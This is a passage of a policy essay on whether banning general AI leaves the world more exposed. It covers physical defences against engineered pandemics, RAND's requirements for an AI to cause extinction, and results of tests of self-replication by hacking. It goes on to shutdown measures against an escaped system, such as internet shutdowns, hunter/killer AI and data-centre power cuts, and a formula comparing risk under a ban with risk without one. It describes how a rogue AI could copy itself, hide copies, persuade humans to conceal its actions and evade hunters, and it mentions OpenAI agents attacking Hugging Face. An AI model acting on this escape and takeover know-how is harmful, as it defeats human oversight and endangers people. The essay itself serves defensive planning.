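Real people would not all comply on the first day, and some reusable respirators let unfiltered breath out through a valve, so the figures are useful mainly for comparison. Good respirators help more here than a tenfold improvement in early warning, but they do not end the outbreak, because people still infect their families. If cleaner air also cut infections at home by a quarter, each case would lead to about 0.9 new ones and the outbreak would shrink.

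Ventilation replaces indoor air, and filters clean it. If an infected person breathes out virus at a constant rate into a well-mixed room, supplying six times as much clean air reduces the concentration to a sixth. Lamps that emit far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that barely penetrates skin, can have the same effect without moving any air. In a 2022 experiment, researchers continuously released bacteria into a room-sized chamber, and the lamps lowered the number in the air by about 98%. The benefit would be smaller in a home or office, which has corners, furniture and people talking face to face. The lamps also produce some ozone, and scientists are still studying the effects of long exposure.

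Narrow AI contributes very little to either defence. It might adjust a building's ventilation or forecast which hospitals will run short of masks, but a filter works just as well without it. Compliant states therefore lose almost nothing here by giving up general AI. Biology is more a field where defenders can manage with hardly any AI than a success for narrow tools.

Physical protection does nothing against a disease that spreads through food, water or insects, or one that attacks crops. People also have to know when they need to put on a mask, so a filter that runs all the time is safer.

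### Equipment that nobody has bought

Many governments do not even have enough masks stockpiled. In March 2020 American officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion N95 masks in a year. The national stockpile held about 12 million N95s and 30 million surgical masks, together roughly 1% of that number. The government later bought many more masks and gave away 400 million in early 2022, two years into the pandemic.

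The gap seems easier to close with reusable equipment. A country with 50 million essential workers would need 5 billion disposable masks to give each of them one a day for 100 days, but only 50 million reusable respirators, plus spare filters. At an assumed price of $30 each, the respirators would cost $1.5 billion, which a rich country can easily afford. Someone would also have to store them, check their fit and train people to use them, and almost nobody has organised this on a national scale.

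IFP expects the response to an attack in the near future to look much like the response to Covid-19, with lockdowns while people wait for vaccines and other protection. It also thinks these defences will take years to develop and deploy, even if AI speeds up the research. The delay would therefore exist with or without a ban. Compliant states could shorten it by spending money now, but the failure to do so after Covid-19 killed millions is a bad sign. A country that plans to rely on masks but has not bought any is less prepared than the masks' test results suggest.

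### How far a pathogen could go

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), RAND researchers Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon examined the extreme case, in which an AI tries to kill everyone. They tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they considered nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, and asked whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

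Nuclear weapons did not meet this standard, because people are too numerous and too widely spread. Ordinary climate change did not either, although the deliberate mass production of much stronger greenhouse gases could. The team judged pathogens a plausible threat. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the researchers thought that pathogens could probably be designed to kill nearly everyone infected, and that an AI could probably spread them quickly around the world. The main difficulty would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves.

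Vermeer's team lists four things an AI would have to do to cause human extinction: adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and keep operating after there were no people left to maintain its machines. The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any one of these were missing.

This is useful to defenders because they can watch for attempts to meet the second and third requirements. An AI that needs a laboratory has to get past DNA screening, laboratory security and the suspicions of the people it hires. The fourth requirement may be the hardest for any system to meet in the near future, since data centres depend on power stations, spare parts and technicians. But the list describes what it would take to kill everyone, and compliant states could lose long before everyone was dead.

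### Defeat without extinction

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from Existential Risk Observatory, the non-profit that Otto Barten founded, argues that an AI could gain control over people before killing any of them. Once humans could not take that control back, the AI could carry out the rest of its plan whenever it liked. On this view, it would not at first need machines that run without humans, because the humans under its control would keep the power stations running.

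The objection is right that RAND's test leaves out harms short of extinction. A disease that killed one person in twenty would not threaten extinction, but it could empty hospitals of staff and leave a government unable to search for a rogue system's computers. A threat alone might do as much if leaders believed it. Christiano's point about engineered plagues applies here, since the AI can't be infected. The objection is less convincing about how the AI would gain control. An AI that depends on human technicians would endanger itself by releasing a very lethal pathogen, and a government might guess that it was bluffing.

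Physical protection affects this contest more directly than it affects extinction. If a country's engineers, nurses and police can keep working through an outbreak, its government can refuse demands that an unprepared government would have to consider, though refusing would still mean accepting casualties. In the illustrative outbreak, with good respirators and an early alarm, about 220,000 people had caught the disease by the time the vaccine was ready.

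## Shutting down a general AI that is already loose

A government that keeps functioning during an attack still has to remove the system behind it, which is hardest once copies are running on machines the developer never owned. METR's 2024 post *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* gave an early account of this danger, and researchers have since begun to measure how close AI systems are to posing it.

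### What an escaped system needs

To survive and spread, an escaped system needs machines, electricity, network access, money and, for now, human help. Defenders can try to cut off any of these.

A model with a trillion weights needs about 16 H100 chips, so it could not run on phones or office computers unless it split itself among many of them and ran very slowly. Smaller models are easier to hide. Electricity use would not reveal a single copy of either, because even 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 21 kilowatts, roughly as much as two electric showers.

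A copy that loses its network connection can still run, but it cannot reach new machines or coordinate with other copies. If the system has money, it can rent machines instead of breaking into them, but a bank can freeze its accounts if it recognises them. People have to replace chips that fail. A system that rents its machines does not need to persuade anyone to do this, because the cloud company's technicians maintain the hardware without knowing what runs on it.

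Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, gives a similar list of "survival dependencies": data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and power. He thinks an advanced AI would need all five to operate globally but could survive in one region with only some of them. Defenders who cut off only one or two might therefore stop a worldwide takeover but leave copies running.

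### How well current systems copy themselves

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results for 11 tests of the skills a system would need, such as passing a financial company's identity checks or buying computing power. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models were good at getting money and machines, but worse at installing copies and keeping access to the machines.

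AISI thought these models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The tests were simplified, and a real system would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance of completing each of four steps, it would complete all four about 13% of the time, although it could retry after any failure that nobody noticed.

Newer results are more worrying. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Palisade Research tested whether models could break into a machine and set up a working copy of a model there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, up from 6% for the earlier Opus 4. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33%, up from 0% for GPT-5. Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model that runs on a single older Nvidia chip, also succeeded in 33%. Palisade also showed that a copy could break into another machine and copy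 itself again, in a chain of three hops.

In these tests, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 installed an open-weight model rather than copies of themselves, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep their own models' weights private. Unlike an open-weight model, a closed model would first have to steal its own weights, which should be much harder in a well-guarded data centre.

An AI's ability to copy itself also does not guarantee that it will survive. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, criticises earlier tests for often leaving out persistence and the need to pay for computing power. In its own tests, eight models succeeded on 65% of the model-task combinations. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts the threshold for autonomous replication at tasks that take weeks, far above the two hours and 17 minutes that METR measured for GPT-5. Later models have narrowed that gap, but nobody has publicly shown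 that any model could support itself for months while people tried to remove it.

If a rogue AI could copy itself, defenders would have to delete copies faster than new ones appeared. Suppose there are 1,000 copies and the number doubles every day. If defenders delete 40% of the copies each day, about 237,000 will remain after 30 days, but if they delete 60%, only about one will. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that copies that are better at evading detection outlast the others, so the survivors would also tend to be the hardest to find.

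A modest improvement in the defenders' speed could therefore decide the outcome. So could anything that slowed the copying, even if it deleted nothing.

### What the United States could do alone

Vermeer looked for measures that could work after a system had spread around the world. He assumed the system posed an imminent and catastrophic threat, and considered only measures that the United States might carry out alone, at short notice and with global reach. Three met these conditions: nuclear explosions in space, an internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools.

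#### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse. The fast first part of the pulse creates sudden voltages in wires and circuits. Its field peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna and perhaps destroy the small components connected to it.

Buildings weaken the pulse considerably. Metal siding without windows cuts its strength by a factor of ten, and large data centres may be among the better-shielded buildings. Many electronic devices also have some protection against static electricity, which would help them survive. Vermeer thinks nobody could know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

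The strongest effects also cover a fairly small area. An explosion below 100 kilometres may affect more than a million square kilometres, but only about 100,000 of them receive more than three-quarters of the peak strength. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take:

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

The explosions could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between them. They would look to other nuclear powers like the start of a nuclear war.

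An electromagnetic pulse would probably do more harm to power grids than to well-shielded computers. The blackout might still hurt the system, but hospitals and water companies would lose power too. If the system had backups or shielded robots, the attack could leave people less able to fight it. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable, especially when defenders know where the system is and can cut power to its data centres.

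#### An internet shutdown

An internet shutdown would aim to stop copies from spreading and coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to do it.

The first method uses the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to share information about where to send data. If all the large backbone companies withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and a capable system might set up new routes through smaller networks.

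The second option targets the domain name system, which turns names such as a bank's web address into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations operate its 13 root servers, and nine of the twelve have their headquarters in the United States, which makes this the easier option for the US government. But other servers keep copies of the addresses, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. The larger problem is that people need the names much more than a rogue AI does, since it could store the numerical addresses and use those instead.

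The third option is to disconnect the internet physically. More than 99% of intercontinental traffic reportedly goes through undersea cables, and a few exchange points handle a very large share of the traffic between networks. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Some would still get through, because there are more than 1,000 exchanges and more than 600 active or planned cables, as well as satellites and private links between large companies.

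Even a successful shutdown would only contain the system. Defenders would still have to find and delete the copies, and organise the search without the internet. But a shutdown could help if it slowed copying enough. In the earlier example, where defenders delete 40% of copies a day, the number of copies starts to fall once daily growth drops below about 67%.

#### Specialised AI tools

Vermeer describes two kinds of tool. "Digital vermin", an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves onto computers and run useless calculations, much as some malware secretly mines cryptocurrency on other people's machines. This would leave less processing power for the rogue system. A hunter/killer AI would look for copies of the rogue system and delete them.

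Both tools would have to break into machines. Vermeer thinks this would be practical, since a rogue system that could do it would already exist. It is less certain that compliant states could do the same, because the rogue system might be the only one of its kind and held by someone else.

The vermin would also have to change themselves to survive in new environments, and the rogue system might learn to remove them. Ideally they would have an off switch for people to use after the crisis, but the rogue system might find it and use it. Vermeer regards the switch as optional, because stopping the rogue system could matter more than the damage left behind.

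He finds none of the three options reliable. AI tools seem more likely to work than the other two, but they are highly speculative. He would combine the measures, perhaps sending out the tools first, then restricting the internet, and keeping nuclear explosions as the last resort. He also concludes that governments should coordinate before a crisis and that preventing one matters most.

### Whether a hunter could stay narrow

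A hunter/killer AI has to defeat an opponent that adapts while staying under human control, and Vermeer suspects it may not be able to do both. If people restrict what the hunter can do, the rogue system may beat it, but if they give it the same freedom as the rogue system, they may lose control of it too.

His counterpoint is that defenders could give the hunter whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to gather computing power from many machines. This might make up for the restrictions if more computing power makes the hunter more capable, which is a reasonable assumption but not a certain one. KataGo, the Go program, still lost most of its games against the ring attack when it searched ten million positions per move.

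Vermeer treats the hunter as a narrow system whose agency has been removed or restricted. A simple hunter could certainly fit that description. Welchia, a worm released in August 2003, removed another worm, Blaster, from infected computers and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Welchia only followed fixed instructions, but it overloaded many networks while looking for new computers to infect, so even a very narrow hunter can do considerable damage.

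But the Blaster worm did not resist removal. A rogue general AI could disguise its copies, offer the hunter a fake target, or persuade an administrator to block the hunter. A hunter that could respond to all of this would need to understand software, networks and human deception, and make plans that draw on all three. Under the strict reading of "narrow", such a hunter would almost certainly be illegal.

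The loose reading would allow a general model if its owner restricted it to hunting the rogue system. But those restrictions depend on the owner controlling the machines the model runs on, and a hunter that spreads would run on machines the rogue system might already control. The rogue system could capture a copy, study it and perhaps remove its restrictions. Defenders could avoid this by keeping the hunter in a guarded data centre and letting it send out only simple deletion programs. This seems much safer, although it would make the hunter slower and dependent on a working network.

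### Containing the system before removing it

Gruetzemacher would use a hunter only after cutting off what the system needs. He separates the response into containment, which stops the system from operating freely, and threat neutralisation, which removes the remaining danger. He thinks a hunter suits the second stage better because a hunter cannot immediately cut off a system's machines or power. Vermeer suggests almost the reverse order.

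Containing the system before hunting down its copies makes more sense if it is spreading quickly. If defenders stop all new copying and then delete half of the remaining copies each day, only about one of 10,000 copies will be left after two weeks. A narrower hunter might also be enough, because the copies could no longer warn each other about it. But containment would also cut off a hunter that relied on the network, so technicians might have to carry it from site to site.

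The measures depend on how severe the incident is and whether the system is hostile. Gruetzemacher's accidental cases include AI systems that interact too quickly for people to intervene, like automated traders in a stock-market crash.

| Class | Against a hostile system | After an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular machines, defensive AI | Automatic kill switches and points where a human must approve |
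| 1 | Shutting down networks and data centres, with international help | Emergency shutdown orders and splitting up national networks |
| 2 | Shutting down power and factories despite catastrophic harm | Shutdowns in many countries and cutting links between them |

Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents. These act automatically and are easy to reset, like the ones that suspend stock trading after a sharp fall. Against a hostile system, officials would escalate deliberately and keep each measure in place until they had verified that the danger was over. They would still need to act quickly, because Gruetzemacher describes a short "self-exfiltration window" in which a highly capable system has escaped but still depends on computers that people can identify. If officials miss the window, they may need Class 2 measures for a system that Class 1 measures could have stopped.

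He proposes that officials use a measure when the expected damage from the incident is at least as great as the damage from the measure itself. As an invented example, suppose that a week without a region's internet would cost $50 billion, and an escaped system might do $1 trillion of damage. If the shutdown had a 50% chance of preventing this, officials would need to believe there was at least a 10% chance of the damage happening:

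0.1 × 0.5 × $1 trillion = $50 billion

If hospitals, shops and power companies had prepared to work offline, the shutdown might cost only $10 billion, and a 2% chance would be enough to justify it. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to prepare food, medicine and power supplies for a shutdown. He argues that officials will act sooner if they expect their measures to do less harm. He also thinks credible preparations might deter a hostile system, though this assumes the system has something to gain by waiting.

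Removing the last copies could be the hardest part. A hostile system might leave dormant copies that restart when the network returns. In the earlier example, 100 surviving copies would grow back to 10,000 in less than a week. Gruetzemacher notes that governments could keep some restrictions in place indefinitely, or replace the affected computers and networks, but he doubts that they would do so unless the damage had been enormous. Governments would be strongly tempted to reconnect everything after a month with no sign of the system, even though that would not prove that every copy was gone.

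The framework's steps are in a good order, but they are not yet an emergency plan. Gruetzemacher doesn't cover how to detect an incident and confirm its cause, and he acknowledges that he has not worked out the international coordination needed to deal with a system that has spread widely.

### Why cutting the power is not simple

Turning off a data centre is much less extreme than turning off the internet. Vermeer left such local measures out of his study because he was looking for options with global reach, although he thinks they may be important. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines the idea for the United States. Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on computers that officials can identify.

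They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly. If companies refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court, which might take far longer than the system needed to copy itself. They would also have to find the right building, and cutting its grid power might not stop the system. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost grid power. A dependable off-switch therefore has to work inside the building and also disconnect the backup supply.

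American politicians have begun to propose shutdown laws. The bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act would ensure developers can slow, suspend or shut down dangerous systems. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) reports that the bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, but had stalled by September. According to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track another bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, on 16 September 2026.

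A developer's off switch would help while the system still ran on the developer's computers, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. It would do little about a copy running on a stolen or rented machine. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals more broadly for settling who may order a shutdown but not how anyone would carry it out.

In Britain, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems and data centres (ITPro, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government refused because blocking dangerous models in Britain would achieve little if they remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This is a fair objection to relying on a British switch, but it is also a reason for many countries to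 have one.

### What an agreement beforehand would change

Vermeer's pessimistic conclusions apply to one country acting alone and in a hurry. Members of a narrow-only regime would already have a treaty, inspectors and probably a chip register. They could also agree in advance which data centres to turn off, who may give the order, and what evidence is enough to justify it.

| Measure | Main problem for the United States alone | What prior agreement could change | What would still go wrong |
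|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | Other nuclear powers may retaliate | Warnings and consent would lower the risk | Shielded computers may survive while power grids fail |
| Withdrawing internet routes | Many backbone companies are abroad | Governments could order them to act together | The system may find other routes |
| Closing the root servers | Three operators are abroad | All twelve could act at once | The system can use numerical addresses |
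| Hunter/killer AI | Breaking into foreign computers may look like an attack | States could let the hunter in | It may lose, or escape control |
| Turning off data centres | Washington has no authority abroad | Each state could shut down its own sites | Some chips are in unknown places |

An international agreement would help most with data centres. The MIRI draft treaty would put every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility, so states would have a list of nearly all the places where a large system could run. They could turn off the sites where they suspected a copy was running, or all of them if they had no suspects.

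This would also be much faster than negotiating during the crisis. If an escaped system has ten copies and doubles them every day, there will be about 164,000 after two weeks. Even a few days' delay could mean that dozens of governments have to deal with a problem that began at one company.

Unregistered chips would limit what a shutdown could achieve. If about a million AI chips remained unaccounted for, as Koopmanschap and Barten's figures suggest, and each was similar to an H100, they could run up to 62,500 copies of a trillion-weight model. The rogue AI would probably reach only a small fraction of these chips, because most would be scattered, switched off or already in use. But it could also use computers in states outside the agreement. Members might then have to cut their network links to those states, which would be difficult if one of them were a major economy.

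A hostile state or the rogue system might trigger the switches to damage an economy, or disable them before they were needed. Gruetzemacher recommends that a circuit breaker disconnect the system if somebody tampers with it, but this would make it easier for a saboteur to cause a needless shutdown. Physical switches would be harder to attack over a network, and requiring two people to restart a site would stop a single bribed employee from doing so. Defenders would also need a few isolated data centres exempt from the general shutdown, because their own narrow tools would otherwise stop working too.

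RAND's crisis exercise suggests what joint drills would have to practise. Smith and colleagues report that the players did not know which robots, vehicles and control systems they could shut down separately, or which infrastructure to disconnect first. Companies owned most of these systems, and foreign manufacturers had built many of the robots. Some players wanted shutdown switches in the hardware itself, in case an attacker had already taken over the software.

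The players also needed a way to talk to each other if the AI had compromised ordinary telephones and networks. They wanted a back channel to China, set up before any crisis, because they expected to need China's help against a rogue system. They could not agree on what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the response.

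Uncertainty about the attacker also delayed the players' response, because they could not prepare for a Chinese attack and an uncontrolled AI at once. A prior agreement could make the first steps the same regardless of the attacker. For example, each state might isolate any data centre that showed signs of a break-in and tell the others within an hour, without accusing anyone. Governments could then argue about responsibility after the copies had stopped spreading.

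Compliant states would still need to agree on what counts as an emergency. In 2025, RAND found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommended mandatory incident reports, regular exercises and better tracking of computing power. It also warned that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it.

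The agreement could also offer immunity to members of a covert project who immediately reported an escape and gave investigators a copy of the AI to study. This might seem unfair to companies that kept to the ban, and it could slightly weaken the deterrent against cheating. But a first-day report from the project's engineers, listing the machines they had lost, could help investigators more than any hunter.

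## Whether a narrow-only regime leaves the world more exposed

Compliant states might well fail to stop a rogue general AI, but banning general AI could still reduce the overall risk because the ban also makes such a system less likely to exist. Whether the ban leaves the world more exposed depends on how much rarer it makes rogue systems compared with how much it weakens the defence against them.

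### Comparing the two risks

Four probabilities are enough for a first comparison. They all cover the same fixed period:

- *a* is the chance that a rogue general AI appears with the ban.
- *b* is the chance that one appears without the ban.
- *m* is the chance that defence fails if the defenders have only narrow tools.
- *n* is the chance that defence fails if they have general AI.

The risk of disaster is *a* × *m* with the ban and *b* × *n* without it, so the ban lowers the risk when:

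*a* × *m* < *b* × *n*

Nobody knows these values, so the ones here are invented. If a rogue system has a 50% chance of appearing over 20 years without a ban, and defenders with general AI fail 30% of the time, the risk is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. If defenders with only narrow tools fail 90% of the time, three times as often, the ban still lowers the risk as long as *a*, the chance of a rogue system appearing under the ban, is below 0.15 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.17. That is a third of the chance without a ban.

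Whether the ban meets that condition depends on its yearly leak, the chance in any one year that a rogue system appears despite it. With a leak of 1%, *a* is 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or 0.18, and the risk is 0.16, slightly worse than with no ban. With a leak of 0.5%, the risk is about 0.09. Governments would find it very hard to tell which of these bans they had, because the chance of going ten years without a rogue system is 95% with the smaller leak and 90% with the larger.

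So far, the comparison assumes that the defenders' own general AIs stay loyal. Bengio, among others, doubts that anyone can guarantee this. If the chance that they turn on their owners adds 0.10 to the risk without a ban, the total becomes 0.25, and a much leakier ban is worth having:

| Yearly leak | *a* over 20 years | Risk with the ban | Compared with 0.15 | Compared with 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
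| 0.5% | 0.10 | 0.09 | Lower | Lower |
| 1% | 0.18 | 0.16 | Slightly higher | Lower |
| 2% | 0.33 | 0.30 | Higher | Higher |

The break-even leak rises from about 0.9% a year to about 1.6%. Two people could therefore agree on how weak narrow tools are and still disagree about the ban, because only one of them trusts general AI.

Governments could also lower *b* without a ban. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes keeping AI chips and weaponizable systems away from rogue actors, much as the great powers have tried to keep fissile material from terrorists. If this halved *b*, the risk without a ban would fall to 0.075, or 0.175 with the defenders' own AIs included. The first figure is slightly lower than the risk under a ban with a 0.5% leak, and the second is about twice that risk. Supporters of a ban should compare it with alternatives like this, since doing nothing is a weak baseline.

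### What the formula leaves out

The yearly risk of defection would probably rise, because a defector needs less equipment as chips and algorithms improve. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) estimates that at recent rates of progress, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could catch up a little over two years after the leader stopped. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

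Suppose the leak starts at 0.5% and grows by a tenth each year, reaching about 3% in the twentieth year. Then *a* over the twenty years is 0.25, and the risk is about 0.23 instead of 0.09. More than two-thirds of this risk falls in the second decade, so a ban that looks very successful for the first ten years can still be a bad choice over the whole period.

Defenders would also have less time to react to each leak. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that freeze their best AI while their computing power keeps growing. The leader is six months ahead, and the visible gap stays the same throughout. If the follower secretly resumes work on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader. That falls to 8.6 months if it waits a year and 5.7 months if it waits two.

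In the model, each country gains 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if they race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once inspectors have about a 32% chance of exposing it in time:

0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5

As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the 32% chance of exposing a cheater, which costs more. After 18.9 months, the necessary inspections cost more than either country gains by cooperating. Gan chose the payoffs and costs as illustrations, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The general result, that inspections eventually cost more than cooperation is worth, is more reliable. It depends only on computing power continuing to grow while the gain from cooperation and the cost of inspecting at a given speed stay the same. A 32% chance of exposure may be enough to deter a calculating government, but one that cheated anyway would have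 a 68% chance of succeeding.

Gan assumes that the honest country can respond by restarting its own programme at once. States that had given up general AI might need a year to rebuild theirs. The cheat needs only 12 months in Gan's model, so these states would have no time to spare even if they responded on the first day. They would have to stop the cheat's project by force or sabotage, which the model does not cover.

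A single value for *m* also doesn't reflect that, under a ban, the first defector faces no equal and can keep improving its system while it stays hidden. A defence that fails 60% of the time against a system caught in its first week might fail nearly every time against one that had run for a year. So *m* depends partly on inspection, and any measure that finds projects sooner lowers both *a* and *m*.

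Finally, the ban may end suddenly. Astral Codex Ten cites the New START nuclear treaty, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran, which lasted barely two years. *Pause For Thought*, the same blog's account of a 2023 debate, warns of a compute overhang, in which developers use all the improved hardware at once when the pause ends, and AI advances in one large jump instead of small steps that people can test. Developers also might not know how to make the new systems any safer. Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* predicts that alignment research would stall during a pause because researchers would lack the evidence to correct mistaken ideas.

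For example, suppose a ban with a 0.5% leak also has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, and a collapse has a 30% chance of leading to disaster. Over 20 years, the possibility of collapse raises the risk of disaster from 9% to about 18%. Better inspections would not reduce this extra risk if the treaty collapsed because of an unrelated war or a change of government.

A ban would also delay whatever protection safe general AI might offer against other dangers. *Pause For Thought* puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, and the chance of death or severe social decline within a century without AI at more than 50%. These are one blogger's guesses, and the 50% figure covers a much wider range of outcomes. Carlsmith uses 0.1% a year for the risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. Even if general AI could remove all of that risk, a 20-year delay would add only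 about 2 percentage points to the risk under a ban. This would rarely change whether a ban leaves the world more exposed over two decades, but it would matter much more over a century.

### Whether a ban favours the least careful

Many opponents of a pause argue that only careful developers would obey it. The objection became common in 2023, after an open letter asked AI companies to pause for at least six months. In Newsweek's *America pausing AI sparks concerns about China making gains*, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that China would not slow down in either commercial or military AI.

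People who thought AI might destroy the world made the argument too. Belrose (2023) gave its fullest version in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. She expected the least safety-conscious researchers to move to countries outside the pause, or to stay and work remotely for foreign companies. Illegal laboratories inside the pause would rent foreign computers, and governments outside it would invest heavily to leap ahead. As the countries outside caught up, those inside would come under pressure to lift the pause quickly, which is the most dangerous way to lift it.

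David Manheim, who took part in the same debate, replied that most treaties do some good even if they fall short of their goals. He pointed to the bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning, and to arms-control treaties that left fewer countries with nuclear weapons than would otherwise have them. These are useful precedents, but a single violation matters less in most of them. A factory that secretly makes ozone-destroying gas does a little damage, whereas one successful general AI project might be enough to defeat everyone else.

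Suppose two of ten developers are careless, and a ban stops only the careful eight. The ban makes things worse only if the careless two get further than they would have otherwise, or if the careful eight would have stopped them. Belrose's points about researchers and investment support the first possibility, and LeCun's confidence in good AI supports the second. Neither establishes that the careless two would be more dangerous overall, because they would also lose the work they had been copying from the other eight.

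Gan's model suggests that this loss could be large, because the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. In the model, a leader with a six-month advantage can therefore stop for 12 months before the follower overtakes it. The 81% comes from fitting the model to other people's assumptions, not from measuring real companies, but it is a good reason to doubt that a short pause would immediately put the follower ahead.

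The model also partly supports the critics, because it suggests that slowing only one side can be worse than either racing or stopping together. Gan tested two rules that slow only the leader, a ceiling on monthly risk and a requirement to use older models for research. They lowered the risk of catastrophe from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65% and 68% respectively. But they raised the worldwide risk from 80% to 97% and 87%, because the follower, which learns about safety half as fast, caught up when both systems were already very capable. A 12-month halt by both countries lowered the worldwide risk to 27%. All these figures depend on invented inputs and on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other.

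*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly concludes that the United States could halt alone for a short time if its lead were large, and use that time to negotiate. With a small lead, it would have to include China from the start.

In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown that might buy "an extra year or two" for safety work. Donald Trump objected that China would catch up, and the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the calls as "fearmongering", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, wants to negotiate a freeze with China instead, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). Some smaller AI companies told NPR they feared a freeze would lock in whoever was ahead. A freeze could both protect the leaders from rivals who obey it and let rivals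 who ignore it catch up.

Carlsmith argues that whether a country gains by racing depends on what its rivals do, though some of this debate assumes that racing always pays off. Suppose a government puts the chance of extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is going to rush, the government has a reason to rush too. But if the rival holds back, rushing raises the government's own risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, and victory may not be worth that. Two such governments could keep an agreement not to rush largely out of self-interest, as long as each believed that the other would keep it.

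*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) identifies the harm states expect from losing control as the crucial variable. When they think this harm outweighs the benefits of technological supremacy, a moratorium can serve their own interests. This makes a ban more plausible between two frightened governments, but it does not answer the original objection, because a government or company that thinks the danger is imaginary would see no extra 40 points. Carlsmith acknowledges that such an actor might rush regardless, so violations of a ban would tend to come from the people who took the fewest precautions. This is another reason to expect a high *m* in the formula.

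A government might also sign the agreement and cheat. Carlsmith notes that the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after joining a convention that banned it but had no effective means of verification. Cheating should be harder under a narrow-only regime, which would have inspectors and chip records. Secret research on algorithms would still leave few traces, however.

### Four ways to improve the odds

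Governments could change how a ban compares with no ban by tightening verification, building defences before the ban begins, keeping a general AI in reserve, or limiting how long the ban lasts. The table starts from the ban with a 1% yearly leak, which came out slightly worse than no ban. The effects are invented, but they show how much each measure would have to achieve.

| Measure | Assumed effect | Risk over 20 years |
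|---|---|---|
| None | *a* = 0.18, *m* = 0.9 | 0.16 |
| Tighter verification | Yearly leak falls to 0.5% | 0.09 |
| Defences built first | *m* falls to 0.7 | 0.13 |
| Reserve AI that never escapes | *m* falls to 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Reserve AI with a 1% yearly chance of escape | *a* rises to 0.33, *m* falls to 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Ten-year limit | *a* = 0.10, *m* = 0.9 | 0.09, plus the risk in the next ten years |

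**Tighter verification** looks best on these numbers, and it may help more than the table shows because finding a project early also lowers *m*. It need not be expensive. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, puts the initial hardware at single-digit billions of dollars and the later cost at perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre. In Gan's model, the agreement stays worthwhile until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, but a two-month delay in responding shortens it to month 10.9. Better inspection is therefore much less useful if governments spend weeks arguing about the findings.

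The main limit is how far states can go in policing AI development. Carlsmith thinks states would need a frightening surveillance system to be highly confident that nobody was doing secret research. Restricting computers is more acceptable, and he suggests the restrictions could become stricter as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues believe their draft treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but that advances in AI could weaken it.

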